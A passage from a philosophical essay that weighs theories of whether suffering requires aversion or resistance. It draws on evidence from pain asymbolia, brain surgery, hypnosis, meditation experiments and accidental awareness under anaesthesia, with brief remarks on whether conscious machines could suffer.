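Corns thinks that suffering typically feels bad but doesn't have to feel like anything. She would say that a small child suffers from the closure of her nursery because of what it does to her development, even if she is having a lovely time at home. The theory therefore requires an agent but no resistance in any of the five senses. The child isn't moving away from anything, has no urge or desire for things to be different, and has no bad feeling that could contain a command. She needs standards that she can fall short of, but she doesn't have to be correcting an error, so for Corns it would be irrelevant whether a blocked control loop kept pushing.

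She also thinks that people can literally share their suffering. For example, a partner who used to do all the shopping and cooking might fall ill and now write the list while the other goes to the shop. Each relies on the other's capacities, so they share a form of domestic agency, and if something disrupts it, they suffer together. In her view, suffering is always bad for the form of agency it disrupts, but not always bad for the person overall. Someone who can no longer manage alone may gain a closer marriage.

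### Disruption without suffering

Corns supports her theory partly by appealing to how people talk. They say that someone suffered a headache, but also a financial loss. Brady replies that a coastline suffers erosion and a chair suffers strain under his weight, though neither is an agent, so if usage decides the matter, it counts against Corns too. He thinks that if you ask people for kinds of suffering, they will mention things like nausea, shame and loneliness, whose obvious common feature is that they feel awful.

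Brady also gives examples in which agency breaks down and nobody suffers. People who have just fallen in love can't concentrate, eat or sleep, and they neglect their friends and work. They may not even be succeeding as lovers, since the person they love may not know they exist. Yet they are blissful. Heroin can disrupt agency even more, but Brady finds it implausible to count the pleasure of the drug, as opposed to its aftermath, as suffering. Another example is an idler who doesn't yet know that his parents have decided to cut off his allowance unless he gets a job. If idling is a form of agency, his is seriously threatened, but he hardly seems to be suffering.

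Corns could say that the lover does suffer as an eater and a sleeper, and that being in love is worth it. Because she separates suffering from feeling, the lover's bliss is no evidence against this. She could also deny that the disruption is significant, since a few missed meals rarely do much harm. That reply is harder to make about heroin, which can stop a person breathing. She could accept that the idler suffers, but in a way that matters very little and will probably do him good. Or she could deny that idling has norms that a person might fail to meet, but then she may have to deny that supporting Celtic has them too.

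These replies are consistent, but they don't explain a case from surgery. Two patients are each given a drug that relaxes their muscles so completely that a machine has to breathe for them. One is unconscious, but the other's anaesthetic has failed. Neither can move or speak, though the conscious patient can still think. If suffering is lost agency, the unconscious patient should be suffering at least as much. But people ask for anaesthetics because they believe they will suffer less if they are unconscious. Corns could reply that the operation serves the unconscious patient's needs as a living body, but it serves the conscious patient's needs just as well.

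### Suffering without disruption

Brady also describes a man who suffers although his agency is intact. His relationship has ended, and every night he cries himself to sleep, full of regret. Every day he goes for a run, works productively and then enjoys himself with friends. He looks forward to falling in love again. Brady thinks the man clearly suffers at night, and that it would be implausible to say the crying disrupts his agency as a sleeper, because he then falls into a deep sleep.

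Corns could answer that the man has lost a form of agency, that of being someone's partner. But he is just as single at lunchtime, so this doesn't explain why he suffers at midnight. A better answer is that at midnight he has lost control of his thoughts, which keep returning to what he could have done differently. Corns counts being unable to think, for example in a place that is too noisy, as a disruption of psychological agency. But roadworks outside an office may disrupt people's thinking far more than regret disrupts his, and he is still much more miserable than they are.

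Düringer (2023), in *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass*, accepts that people who suffer plan and do less than before, but regards this as a symptom of suffering. If a man has just learned that he is terminally ill and cannot get on with anything, a theory of suffering should explain what is stopping him. This objection resembles the complaint that desire theories get the explanation backwards, since it seems natural to say that he can't work because he is suffering. Corns can reply that his illness is already disrupting his agency, and that his failure to work is part of the disruption, not an effect of it. This reply is plausible for an illness, but less plausible when the bad news is about a stranger's child, because such news can take away his abilities only by upsetting him.

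Düringer's own proposal, drawn from the philosopher Simone Weil, is that to suffer is to be forced to endure what one cannot endure. Weil wrote mostly about affliction, an extreme form of suffering that destroys a person's personality, and she compared its victim to a workman caught in a machine. Düringer thinks ordinary suffering lies on the same scale. But people can suffer from back pain for decades, so "cannot endure" must mean something weaker than its literal meaning. The word "forced" also implies some resistance, because people can't be forced to endure something they don't object to.

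### Suffering that never stops

Corns admits that her theory makes suffering "constant and inevitable", because complex agents have more norms than they can fully satisfy at once. A nurse who must choose between staying late with a dying patient and going home to her children will let someone down either way. Corns asks why anyone should assume that suffering is exceptional. She adds that not all suffering matters equally or creates the same obligation to relieve it.

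This fits badly with her requirement that the disruption be significant. If falling short of any norm is enough, everybody suffers all the time, but it is hard to see why a knock on the elbow doesn't count as suffering. If the disruption must be significant, constant suffering doesn't follow from the fact that nobody satisfies every norm. She could argue that most people always have at least one serious disruption, such as debt, a bad knee or a brother who won't speak to them. That may be true of many people, but it would need evidence.

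Corns's theory would also make the word "suffering" less useful in a hospital. Doctors who want to relieve suffering need to identify the patients who feel terrible, but under her definition everyone on the ward would be suffering, including the doctors. Her theory may still describe something important. A child who is content but isn't learning to speak needs help, and we would miss her if we only counted bad feelings. But we can say that things are going badly for her without saying that she is suffering.

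### An argument from pain and remorse

In 2025, Brady gave a more general argument that suffering must be an experience. By then he thought that everyday language did not settle the question, since each side can explain away the other's examples. The new argument is aimed at every theory that identifies suffering with damage to some objective good, whether agency, health or flourishing:

1. On such a theory, a state is suffering to the extent that it undermines the good in question.
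2. So a state that promotes this good cannot be suffering.
3. Pain and remorse promote it when they are appropriate responses.
4. Appropriate pain and remorse are real suffering.
5. So all such theories are false.

The pain of a burn makes people protect the burnt hand more reliably than merely knowing about the burn would. Remorse makes people apologise when they might have talked themselves out of a mere belief that they had done wrong. Brady concludes that agency is working well in both cases.

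In reply to the second step, Corns says that if she were dangerously overweight, hunger would disrupt her agency as a living body but might be good for that body overall. Brady answers that the benefit comes from eating less, not from being hungry, and that she should take a pill that stopped the hunger if one existed. Corns also says that it can be right for remorse to disrupt a person's life, because someone who has wronged a friend shouldn't carry on untroubled until they have made amends. Brady replies that feeling remorse is itself the agent functioning properly.

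But a state can disrupt an activity today and protect it in the long run. The pain of a sprained ankle stops a postman from doing his round this week so that he can do it next month. Brady would rightly say that the pain helps the postman deal with his injury even now, but it also keeps him off his feet. So Corns can reject the second step, and the argument does not refute her theory.

Tyler Tate, who has written about children's suffering, rejects the fourth step instead. He thinks that pain a child needs to grow up well, such as the pain of discipline, isn't suffering. Brady has a strong reply, which is that grief belongs to a good human life and is still a clear case of suffering. Even if Brady's general argument succeeded, it would show only that suffering must be felt, not that it requires a desire for the feeling to stop.

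### Panic when control fails

Another way to avoid the counterexamples is to require that the disruption feel bad. As Düringer explains, Tom McClelland holds that suffering is a severely unpleasant disruption of a person's whole conscious life by a mental state that the mind can't yet accommodate. For example, the belief that someone you love is dead conflicts with your plans, habits and expectations, and you suffer until your mind has adjusted to it. Happy news can be just as disruptive, as when a woman who had given up hope of conceiving learns that she is pregnant. McClelland requires unpleasantness partly to exclude such cases, and the requirement also excludes falling in love.

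The blogger Hoffman, in *Suffering as Cybernetic Failure*, compares suffering to losing one's balance. If you lean slightly while standing, you feel a slight impulse to return to the centre. If someone pushes you too far for this to work, you panic and flail. Hoffman thinks sadness and frustration are like the push, and become suffering when a person experiences them as a breakdown of control. In his view, most people don't notice that the sadness and the breakdown are separate because they usually occur together. A judo student learns to fall without panicking by treating the loss of one position as part of moving to another. Hoffman reports learning to relax the panic selectively by holding yoga poses near the limit of his range.

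For Hoffman, suffering requires a felt loss of control as well as unpleasantness. Someone who sways and recovers is therefore not suffering, and neither is someone who fails but can give up the posture they were trying to hold. He thinks training can remove the feeling of lost control and leave the sadness.

A commenter asked whether this failure was like a thermostat whose furnace is too weak to heat the house, or like one whose broken thermometer makes it switch the furnace on and off at random. Hoffman answered that it could be either. But only the broken thermometer produces anything like flailing, since the weak furnace runs steadily at full power, and someone in despair may neither flail nor keep trying at full effort.

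Hoffman's evidence is mostly what he has noticed in his own body, and his standard for suffering is very high. He says that people don't experience their sadness as suffering when it doesn't make them want to die, feel that they deserve to die, or feel "profoundly dysregulated". A woman in pain from gallstones may have no such thoughts and be breathing calmly, but most people would still say she is suffering.

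### Being unable to act on an aversion

In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, the psychologist Edelman (2022) holds that a system may suffer when it is averse to its own state and can't do anything about it. In his view, a state becomes good or bad for a creature only because the creature can act on it. Learning and natural selection make some states attractive and others aversive. Some aversive states are painful, and some pains amount to suffering.

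The ability to act can make a state bad even though the inability to act turns it into suffering, because the two can belong to different times. A trapped fox's pain is aversive because foxes have long been able to pull away from what hurts them, and the fox suffers because it now can't. If Edelman is right, Strawson's Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and have never been able to act, would have no bad feelings, provided that turning their attention elsewhere doesn't count as acting.

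Some people who can act on their aversion still suffer. A patient with a morphine button may leave it alone for an hour because her son is visiting and she wants a clear head. On Edelman's first description she isn't suffering, because she could end the pain whenever she liked, but the hour may still be dreadful. Edelman also describes suffering as a bad feeling that one can't escape "by simply wishing it away". That description covers the patient, since she has to press the button, but it also covers a stubbed toe. It therefore counts almost every pain as suffering, unless the pain must also last or be severe.

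Edelman discusses whether engineers should build conscious machines. He compares a system that merely receives information about its condition to a video game player, who can ignore the health bar. If the bar were connected to the player's vital organs, losing points would really hurt. He thinks a self-driving car wired this way would feel pain when it drifted out of its lane. His argument assumes that consciousness depends on computation, which many philosophers dispute.

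### Being unable to step back

According to Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, a being can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious, so a person in dreamless sleep isn't suffering.
- It has a conscious model of itself, which makes an experience feel like its own.
- The experience has negative valence. The being doesn't have to understand its preferences, but it has to want the experience to end.
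- The model is "transparent", which means that the being experiences what the model presents as plain reality, not as something its mind has produced.

Metzinger does not claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. He thinks the essence of suffering is being forced to identify with a bad state and being unable to detach from it. Edelman illustrates transparency with dreams. Ordinary dreamers don't realise that they are dreaming, whereas lucid dreamers do and may even take control of the dream. A woman who realises during a nightmare that she is asleep may still see the monster but find it less frightening. Most people can't get the same relief from a toothache by telling themselves that it is only brain activity.

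Metzinger also connects suffering with a loss of control. Illness limits what people can do with their bodies, pain keeps their attention on the place that hurts, and in insomnia or depression they can't stop repetitive thoughts. This account fits the man who weeps at night, who can get away from his regret at work but not in bed. It also explains why the lover and the unconscious surgical patient aren't suffering, since the lover isn't in a bad state and the patient isn't conscious.

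Metzinger therefore adds to unpleasantness a self that owns the experience and can't step back from it. None of this requires the being to move or even try to. Resistance enters only through his third condition, which he calls negative valence, because he includes in it wanting the experience to end. A felt-quality theorist could replace this condition with plain unpleasantness and keep the other three, so that suffering would require a self but not aversion.

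The second condition may exclude some beings that most people think can suffer. If a newborn has no sense that its colic is its own, Metzinger has to say that it isn't suffering. He allows for rudimentary self-models and recommends treating any being that has one as though it could suffer. This reduces the risk of a cruel mistake but doesn't show that the condition is correct.

Edelman and Aman Agarwal once proposed that engineers could spare conscious machines from suffering by training them to identify with bare awareness instead of their self-models, as some meditators aim to do. Bad states would still occur and guide behaviour, but they wouldn't belong to anyone. Edelman has since come to doubt that such machines would work well. A person who is about to suffocate can't leave breathing to run by itself, and Edelman considers this suffering at its most extreme. He also doubts that a system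 would learn much from mistakes it regarded as nobody's fault. These doubts concern the machines' usefulness, so they leave open whether a being could have bad experiences that belong to no one.

Metzinger suspects that people underestimate how much of their experience is bad. He and his colleagues had students' phones vibrate ten times a day for a week, and asked the students whether they would take the moment just before each vibration into an eternal afterlife. They said yes to about 31 percent of the moments. In a second version, the researchers asked whether participants would like to relive the moment in this life, and they said yes to just over 28 percent. Metzinger says that these were exploratory studies with unrepresentative participants. The results don't support Corns's claim that suffering is constant, because a moment that isn't worth reliving may only be dull.

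### When there is nothing left to obstruct

Fear shows how a blocked response can be part of a feeling. Kauppinen imagines someone who sees a snarling dog and then realises that it isn't chained. Fleeing now seems called for but impossible. If there were a way to escape, he says, the person would simply leave. On his account, suffering likewise involves a felt wish for a change that seems out of reach.

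But some depressed people may lose all desire, leaving nothing to obstruct. If they still suffer, Kauppinen's account is wrong. He says that a depressed person who is suffering must still be thinking something like "Please God, not this!" Without even that wish, he says, the person would be resigned and no longer suffering.

Corns's theory implies the opposite. On this theory, a person who wants nothing and does nothing is suffering severely, because they have lost most of their psychological and social agency. Metzinger would agree with Kauppinen, because he holds that a being suffers only if it wants its experience to end. So theories that explain suffering as a failure of agency disagree about whether someone who has stopped striving is suffering.

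Kauppinen's denial would be more convincing if he had evidence for the wish apart from the suffering itself. If someone recovered from such a depression and said that it had been terrible but that they had not even wanted it to end, their report would be evidence against him. He could answer that they had forgotten a wish too faint or constant to notice. He could be right, since memories of depression may well be unreliable, but then such memories are also poor evidence that the wish existed.

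## Pain that has stopped bothering the person

Pain is easier to study than depression, because a doctor can prick a patient's hand and watch what happens, while nobody can go back and check whether a depressed person had a faint wish for things to change. Nearly everyone pulls away, but a few people say that it hurts and leave the hand where it is. If the pricking is still unpleasant for them and they really have nothing against it, then unpleasantness does not consist in aversion. If it is no longer unpleasant, they show only that a pain sensation can occur without unpleasantness or aversion, which felt-quality theorists and desire theorists can both accept.

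### Patients who laugh at pinpricks

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described pain asymbolia in 1928. About 30 cases have been reported, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. *Pain suffering and the self* translates a passage in which Schilder and Stengel's patient hardly reacts when they prick, pinch or strike her, and never tries to avoid the examiner. In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) quote another passage, in which a patient laughs, jerks the palm slightly, says "oh hurts, that hurts" and then holds the hand out further.

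*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) reports the most systematic tests. The researchers examined six patients with damage to the insula, a part of the cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. They applied heat and heavy pressure, squeezed the patients' calves, and pricked and pinched their skin. None of the patients withdrew, grimaced or reported anything unpleasant, and some laughed. But their hearts sped up and they sweated, as happens in other people.

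Three of the six also received electric shocks of increasing strength and said when the shock first became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, they called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, versus 3.9 for five control subjects. Berthier and colleagues did not find this difference significant, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have been. The gap between the "painful" and "intolerable" levels was more than 600 percent greater in the patients. They still had an upper limit, so a strong enough shock may have aroused some aversion even in them. Griffith and Kind mention another explanation, that the sensation remains intense whether or not it is painful.

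The indifference extended to threats as well as pain. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) collects examples from the case reports. Patients did not flinch when doctors came at them with hammers, knives and needles. Some put their fingers into flames, and one jammed objects into her eyelids. One man recognised the sound of a lorry's horn but did nothing, and the lorry nearly ran him over. However, one patient did react to visual threats, and another grimaced.

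### Whether the patients feel pain

Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients feel pain at all. Of ten patients Schilder and Stengel described in 1931, two remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report by Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many of the others had aphasia, which made it hard for them to understand or produce speech. When the doctors asked the 1928 patient whether a prick had hurt, she said it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and wondered whether her heart was hurting.

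Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia, like muteness, is probably a symptom of several different conditions. One person may be mute because she cannot process language and another because surgeons have removed her larynx, and looking for an experience that the two share would be a mistake.

Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients have no aphasia and describe what they feel as pain. People whose pain has changed completely may well be unsure what to call it, and anyone who never reports pain may have been misdiagnosed. Duval and Klein also point out that one well-documented patient is enough to show that one ability can be lost without the other. Aphasia alongside asymbolia proves little, because a stroke damages brain areas regardless of their function, and important language areas lie close to the insula.

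They are right about what a single good case could show, but such a case is hard to find. The report by Rubins and Friedman is one of the few with little sign of language trouble, but two of its patients kept denying that the needle hurt. For the dispute about resistance, however, whether the patients called the experience "pain" matters less than whether it was unpleasant. In most of the reports, the patients either say that it doesn't bother them or behave as though it doesn't.

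### Grahek, Klein and Bain

Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) made asymbolia well known among philosophers, thinks that patients keep the sensation of pain but lose the component that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. Bain compares this to a security system that detects a burglar but doesn't sound the alarm.

Grahek's explanation does not account for patients who ignore a lorry's horn or a hammer. People who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so a lack of unpleasant pain does not explain this behaviour. Klein therefore argues, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He writes that they "can no longer conceive of why such events [cuts, burns and scrapes] are bad" (quoted in Klein and Duval, 2023, *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*).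 He connects this with depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself.

As Bain presents it, Klein's view is that pain in asymbolia is as unpleasant as anyone else's but doesn't motivate the patient to act. If that were true, asymbolia would give felt-quality theorists the case they need, because the patients would have unpleasantness without aversion. But Bain asks why, in that case, the patients say that the pain isn't unpleasant, and why they don't wince. He also asks why indifference to one's body should make anyone indifferent to an unpleasant experience. A man who didn't care about the state of his teeth would still want a horrible toothache to stop.

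Bain keeps Klein's idea about care but thinks that losing that care removes the pain's unpleasantness. As an evaluativist, he holds that a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body as bad. Two people may both see that a falling rock will smash a vase, but only the one who cares about the vase feels afraid. Similarly, an asymbolic patient who has stopped caring about his body can feel that something is damaging his hand without the damage striking him as bad, so the pain isn't unpleasant.

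This explains both the pinpricks and the lorry. It explains thirst less well, because the same patients feel thirsty and drink. Bain suggests that caring whether one's body is damaged may be separate from caring whether its needs are met, and that the patients have lost only the first. That is possible, but there seems to be little reason to believe it except that it rescues the theory.

If Bain is right, aversion is not what makes pain unpleasant, so a being could have an unpleasant pain without resisting it. But it would still have to care to some degree about what happened to its body, and Bain insists that such care is a standing evaluation, not merely an inclination to avoid damage.

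### Roger and the ice water

If damage to the insula removes the unpleasantness of pain, a man with almost no insula should not find ice water unpleasant. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested such a man, whom they call Roger, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. When he was 28, an infection destroyed about 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. Researchers had used brain scans to link all three regions to the emotional side of pain.

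At 55, Roger put a hand into water at 0°C on four days. He rated the pain's intensity on two days and its unpleasantness on the other two. His rating reached the top of the scale in three trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. He shouted, grimaced and took his hand out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

So unpleasant pain does not require these regions, at least in a brain that has had 27 years to reorganise. Roger's case makes it harder to say what Berthier and colleagues' patients had lost, but it does not show that they were mistaken about what they felt. Berthier and colleagues examined them soon after their strokes, and asymbolia sometimes goes away. Feinstein and colleagues note that no study had yet replicated the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula.

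### Surgery and morphine

Surgeons have treated chronic pain with lobotomy, which cuts connections in the frontal lobes. Some patients said afterwards that they still had the pain but no longer minded it. Yet they winced and pulled away when somebody caused them new pain. Bain thinks the operation probably made them less anxious about their chronic pain without making it less unpleasant.

This would fit Brady's account of suffering well. The patients would still dislike the sensation but no longer mind the experience, so they would be in unpleasant pain without suffering from it. But wincing at a pinprick shows only that the pinprick was unpleasant. The old pain might no longer be unpleasant, even if new pains still are.

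Surgeons later turned to cingulotomy, which destroys a small area of tissue in or beneath the anterior cingulate cortex. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* reports that 149 of 224 patients had significant relief after the operation, as did 87 of the 156 who were followed for at least three months. "Relief" could mean that the pain was weaker, less unpleasant or less of a worry, so we can't tell from these figures which changed. According to *The cingulum bundle*, the early studies often had no formal assessment after the operation, no proper control group and no blinding.

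The more careful observations suggest that worry about pain changes most. Feinstein and colleagues cite a study in which most patients reported mild improvement a year after a cingulotomy and brooded less about their pain, but still had a lot of it. The only two studies to test a patient with measured heat after the operation both found that the heat felt more intense and more unpleasant than it had before the operation.

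Some patients on morphine similarly say that their pain is still there but that they don't care about it. Duval and Klein say that such remarks are common in emergency rooms, but concede that the patients who make them are "very, very high on morphine". Bain's *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012) mentions evidence that these patients do want the pain to stop and are unbothered only in the sense that it no longer makes them anxious. If so, morphine removes the anxiety but leaves the unpleasantness and the aversion. If the patients instead mean what they seem to say, morphine may remove both the unpleasantness and the aversion.

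### Hypnosis

Patients on morphine aren't usually asked to rate the intensity and unpleasantness of their pain separately, but Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997) asked hypnotised volunteers to do so in *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex*. The volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water, at 47°C. The hypnotist suggested in some sessions that the pain would be more unpleasant, and in others that it would be less unpleasant. The ratings of unpleasantness rose and fell accordingly, but the ratings of intensity did not change significantly.

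The volunteers knew which rating was supposed to change, so they may have only been obliging. The brain scans are some evidence against this, because activity in the anterior cingulate cortex varied with the unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, stayed the same. But Roger has almost no anterior cingulate cortex, and he gave ice water the highest unpleasantness rating on the scale. The activity in the scans may therefore reflect the regulation of pain or the response to it, as Feinstein and colleagues suggest, rather than its unpleasantness.

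In 1999, the same group published experiments in which suggestions about intensity changed ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness, while suggestions about unpleasantness again changed only the unpleasantness ratings. So unpleasantness seems to depend partly on how strong the sensation is, but can also change when the sensation does not.

This evidence fits both the view that unpleasantness is a feeling and the view that it is an aversion. A felt-quality theorist will say that hypnosis made the pain feel less bad, so the volunteers were less eager to be rid of it, while a desire theorist will say that the suggestion weakened their dislike of the sensation, which made the pain less unpleasant. Choosing between these explanations would at least require measuring how much the volunteers wanted to take their hand out, separately from how unpleasant the water felt.

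### The two arrows

Buddhist teachers have long distinguished between a painful feeling and a person's mental reaction to it. In the *Sallatha Sutta*, a discourse from the Pali canon, the Buddha says that when an untrained person has a painful feeling, he grieves, laments and beats his breast. The Buddha compares him to a man hit by one arrow and then another, because he feels both a bodily pain and a mental one. A trained disciple feels only the bodily pain. The Buddha adds that the untrained person is averse to the painful feeling and looks to sensual pleasure for relief, since he knows no other escape.

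People often quote the discourse as saying that pain is inevitable but suffering comes from resistance, which is roughly what it teaches about suffering. But it also implies that the first arrow is unpleasant before anyone is averse to it. The Pali word for feeling in this discourse, *vedanā*, means a feeling that is pleasant, painful or neither, rather than a bare sensation such as warmth or pressure. In the Buddhist account of how suffering arises, craving depends on this feeling and comes after it.

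In another discourse, a splinter of stone has cut the Buddha's foot. His bodily feelings are sharp, racking and disagreeable, but he bears them mindfully and without distress. If this describes a possible state of mind, a person can have an unpleasant pain with no aversion to it. A desire theorist could say that the Buddha dislikes the pain without minding it, in Brady's sense. But the discourses mention no such remaining aversion, and they present the disciple's freedom from aversion as an achievement.

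These texts are religious teachings, not controlled observations, but they show what many meditators are trying to do. They also suggest the prediction that if meditation removes only the second arrow, the distress will go but the pain will remain as unpleasant as it was.

### Meditators in the laboratory

Perlman, Salomons and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Effects on Pain Intensity and Unpleasantness of Two Meditation Practices*, applied painful heat to long-term meditators and novices. In one practice, focused attention, participants focus on a single object. In the other, open monitoring, they notice whatever they experience, including the pain, without trying to change it or push it away. During open monitoring, the experienced meditators reported a reduction in unpleasantness, but not intensity, compared with the novices. Focused attention made no significant difference.

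*Altered Anterior Insula Activation During Anticipation and Experience of Painful Stimuli in Expert Meditators* (Lutz, McFarlin and colleagues, 2013) compared 14 experts, each with more than 10,000 hours of meditation, with 14 novices during a similar open practice. The experts found painful heat as intense as the novices did but less unpleasant. Their insula was less active than the novices' before the heat arrived and more active while it lasted, which suggests that they dreaded the pain less and attended to it more.

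In *Mindfulness Meditation Is Related to Sensory-Affective Uncoupling of Pain in Trained Novice and Expert Practitioners*, Zorn, Abdoun and colleagues (2020) found that even a little training may make pain less unpleasant. The novices had taken a two-day course and practised for about 20 hours. Both groups rated painful heat as less unpleasant, but no less intense, during open monitoring than when they distracted themselves. The gap between the two ratings was wider in the experts, especially when the heat lasted 16 seconds rather than 8. The experts also scored lower on a questionnaire about catastrophizing.

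A more recent analysis did not find the same separation. *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Distinct Multivariate Neural Signatures to Reduce Pain* (Riegner, Dean and colleagues, 2025) combined two randomised trials with a total of 115 healthy people. The researchers tested their response to heat at 49°C, then assigned 37 of them to four sessions of mindfulness training, 20 to a sham version, 19 to a placebo cream and 39 to listening to a book. Mindfulness reduced both intensity and unpleasantness more than any of the alternatives did. Beginners may therefore get relief partly because the sensation itself weakens. But these beginners had learned to attend to their breath, and the experts in the other experiments were practising something else, so the results don't directly conflict.

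The studies of experts did not randomly assign people to long-term meditation, so those who keep it up may have been unusually calm about pain to begin with. The results of Perlman and colleagues partly address this, because a person who is simply stoical should be stoical in both kinds of practice. Expectation is harder to rule out, because experienced meditators know what open monitoring is meant to do, and many have heard of the two arrows. The sham training in the randomised trials was a check on expectation, but only for beginners. All of these experiments also rely on people's own ratings.

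### What an unpleasantness rating measures

The experts' ratings of unpleasantness fell in the experiments, which doesn't quite match the prediction from the two arrows. If the experts had removed only their aversion, those ratings should have stayed the same.

The scales may explain this. Feinstein and colleagues tested Roger with standard instructions that compare pain to a radio. Intensity is like how loud the radio is, and unpleasantness is like how "disturbing or bothersome" the sound is. Someone who follows these instructions will give a low unpleasantness rating to a pain that feels bad but doesn't bother them. Roger, who was diabetic, drew this distinction himself. He said that pricking his finger for a blood test was painful but that he had to do it, and he agreed when the interviewer asked whether it therefore bothered him less. Researchers can't use a scale that treats "unpleasant"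 and "bothersome" as the same thing to find out whether a pain can be unpleasant without bothering the person.

The other possibility is that the ratings are accurate and giving up aversion to a pain makes it less unpleasant. A desire theorist would expect this. A felt-quality theorist can accept it too, by treating aversion as a cause of the unpleasantness. People who brace against a pain may tense their muscles, watch for the next twinge and frighten themselves, which could make the pain feel worse. The report on LessWrong that pain becomes unrecognisable once aversion drops away fits both explanations, but it doesn't fit the idea that the pain itself (the "first arrow") stays exactly as it was.

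If unpleasantness consists in aversion, as desire theory holds, a person with no aversion should find the heat neutral. The experts rated it less unpleasant than the novices did, but not neutral. A desire theorist will say that they still had some aversion, which is quite likely, since hardly anyone claims to get rid of it completely. But, as with the self-inflicted pinch, the theorist needs evidence of that aversion other than the unpleasantness itself.

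In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?*, Bain says that cases like these generally end in an impasse. Whenever someone seems to have an unpleasant pain without wanting it to stop, the desire theorist can deny that the pain is unpleasant or insist that the person has a desire that is hard to notice. Bain therefore relies on a different argument, adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Imagine a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about turning them on; he is just disposed to do it. His disposition would let us predict what he will do, but it wouldn't make his behavior reasonable. The unpleasantness of a scalding pain does make it reasonable to pull your foot out of the water, so Bain concludes that unpleasantness can't be a mere disposition to get rid of the sensation. This is a good objection to theories that treat aversion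 as a bare urge. It is weaker against theories on which aversion already involves seeing something as bad, though these are closer to evaluativism.

In a better experiment, researchers could ask meditators how bad the heat feels and, separately, how much they want it to stop. They could also record whether the muscles near the heated skin tighten, and give each person a button that ends the heat without penalty. Suppose an expert rates the heat as clearly unpleasant, reports no wish for it to end, shows no tension and leaves the button alone. A desire theorist would then have to say that she was wrong about the unpleasantness or that her aversion had no detectable effect. Her leaving the button alone would not prove much by itself, because she might endure the heat for the sake of her practice, as the cook holds on to the pan for the sake of the child, so it would be better to test her when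 she has nothing to gain by sitting still.

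## Suffering without any move away

A meditator who leaves the button alone may have little wish to press it. Other people stay still during plainly terrible experiences because their muscles don't respond, because they are frozen with terror, or because they have decided to. If suffering required movement away, none of these people would be suffering. It is less obvious whether they still have an urge or a desire to get away.

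### Awake under muscle relaxants

Patients do sometimes wake during surgery unable to move. This can happen when they get too little anaesthetic, because many operations also require a muscle relaxant, which neither dulls pain nor causes unconsciousness.

The largest study of such cases is a UK audit known as NAP5. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Pandit, Wang and Andrade analysed 141 reports that a panel had judged to be at least possible cases of awareness. One patient wanted to scream but couldn't, and later described feeling imprisoned in their own body. Another tried to cry so that the staff would see they were awake. Of the five readings of resistance, these patients clearly lack only movement away. They have urges, and they want the experience to end. An imperativist can say that the pain still contains its command. In control terms, the drug has cut the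 connection to the output, so the system can't reduce the error.

Of the patients who were distressed, 67 percent were distressed mainly by the paralysis and only 11 percent named pain alone, so it might seem that failing to move was itself the suffering. Almost a fifth of the reports came from patients who woke at the end, when the anaesthetic wore off before the muscle relaxant did. According to Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, 85 percent of these patients were distressed at being awake and paralysed, although the surgery was over or nearly over.

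But paralysis didn't distress everyone. The panel found no distress in 65 of the 138 cases it could classify, and some of these patients had felt both pain and paralysis. One patient with abdominal pain wanted to ask for painkillers but couldn't speak. The patient found the pain unpleasant but wasn't very worried by the paralysis, knowing that "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". Others thought they were dying, and two thought they were already dead. A patient who was mistakenly given the relaxant too early feared a stroke until the anaesthetist said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it". That patient had flashbacks for only two or three days. Much of the distress therefore seems to have come from what patients thought the paralysis meant.

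The audit covers only people who remembered being awake and told someone, a quarter of them a year or more later. Some patients respond to instructions during surgery and remember nothing afterwards, so the audit may have missed patients who suffered and then forgot. Awareness during paralysis may be more common in emergency departments. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* estimates that 3.3 to 7.4 percent of surviving patients who receive a muscle relaxant and a ventilator there remember being paralysed, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent in operating rooms.

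### Orders that the muscles never carry out

Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, offers an explanation of why paralysis is so distressing. NAP5 found about one case of awareness in 8,000 anaesthetics with a relaxant and one in 136,000 without. Part of the difference may be that an unparalysed patient who starts to wake also starts to move, and the anaesthetist sees it and gives more anaesthetic. But Pandit thinks that paralysis also makes the brain more alert. In outline, his account is as follows:

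1. A surgeon's cut sends signals to lower centres of the brain, which order a movement.
2. These centres also send the cortex a copy of the order, along with the sensation. Neuroscientists call this an efference copy.
3. If the limb moves, the movement produces new sensations. When they match the copy, the cortex has nothing further to do.
4. If a relaxant prevents the movement, the sensations don't match. The cortex becomes aroused and sends stronger orders, which also fail.

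On this account, resistance starts before the patient is aware of anything, and the distress grows as the resistance fails. The account also fits the effects of an epidural, which can block sensation as well as movement. When it blocks both, the brain receives no signals to compare with its motor commands, and the patient is usually calm.

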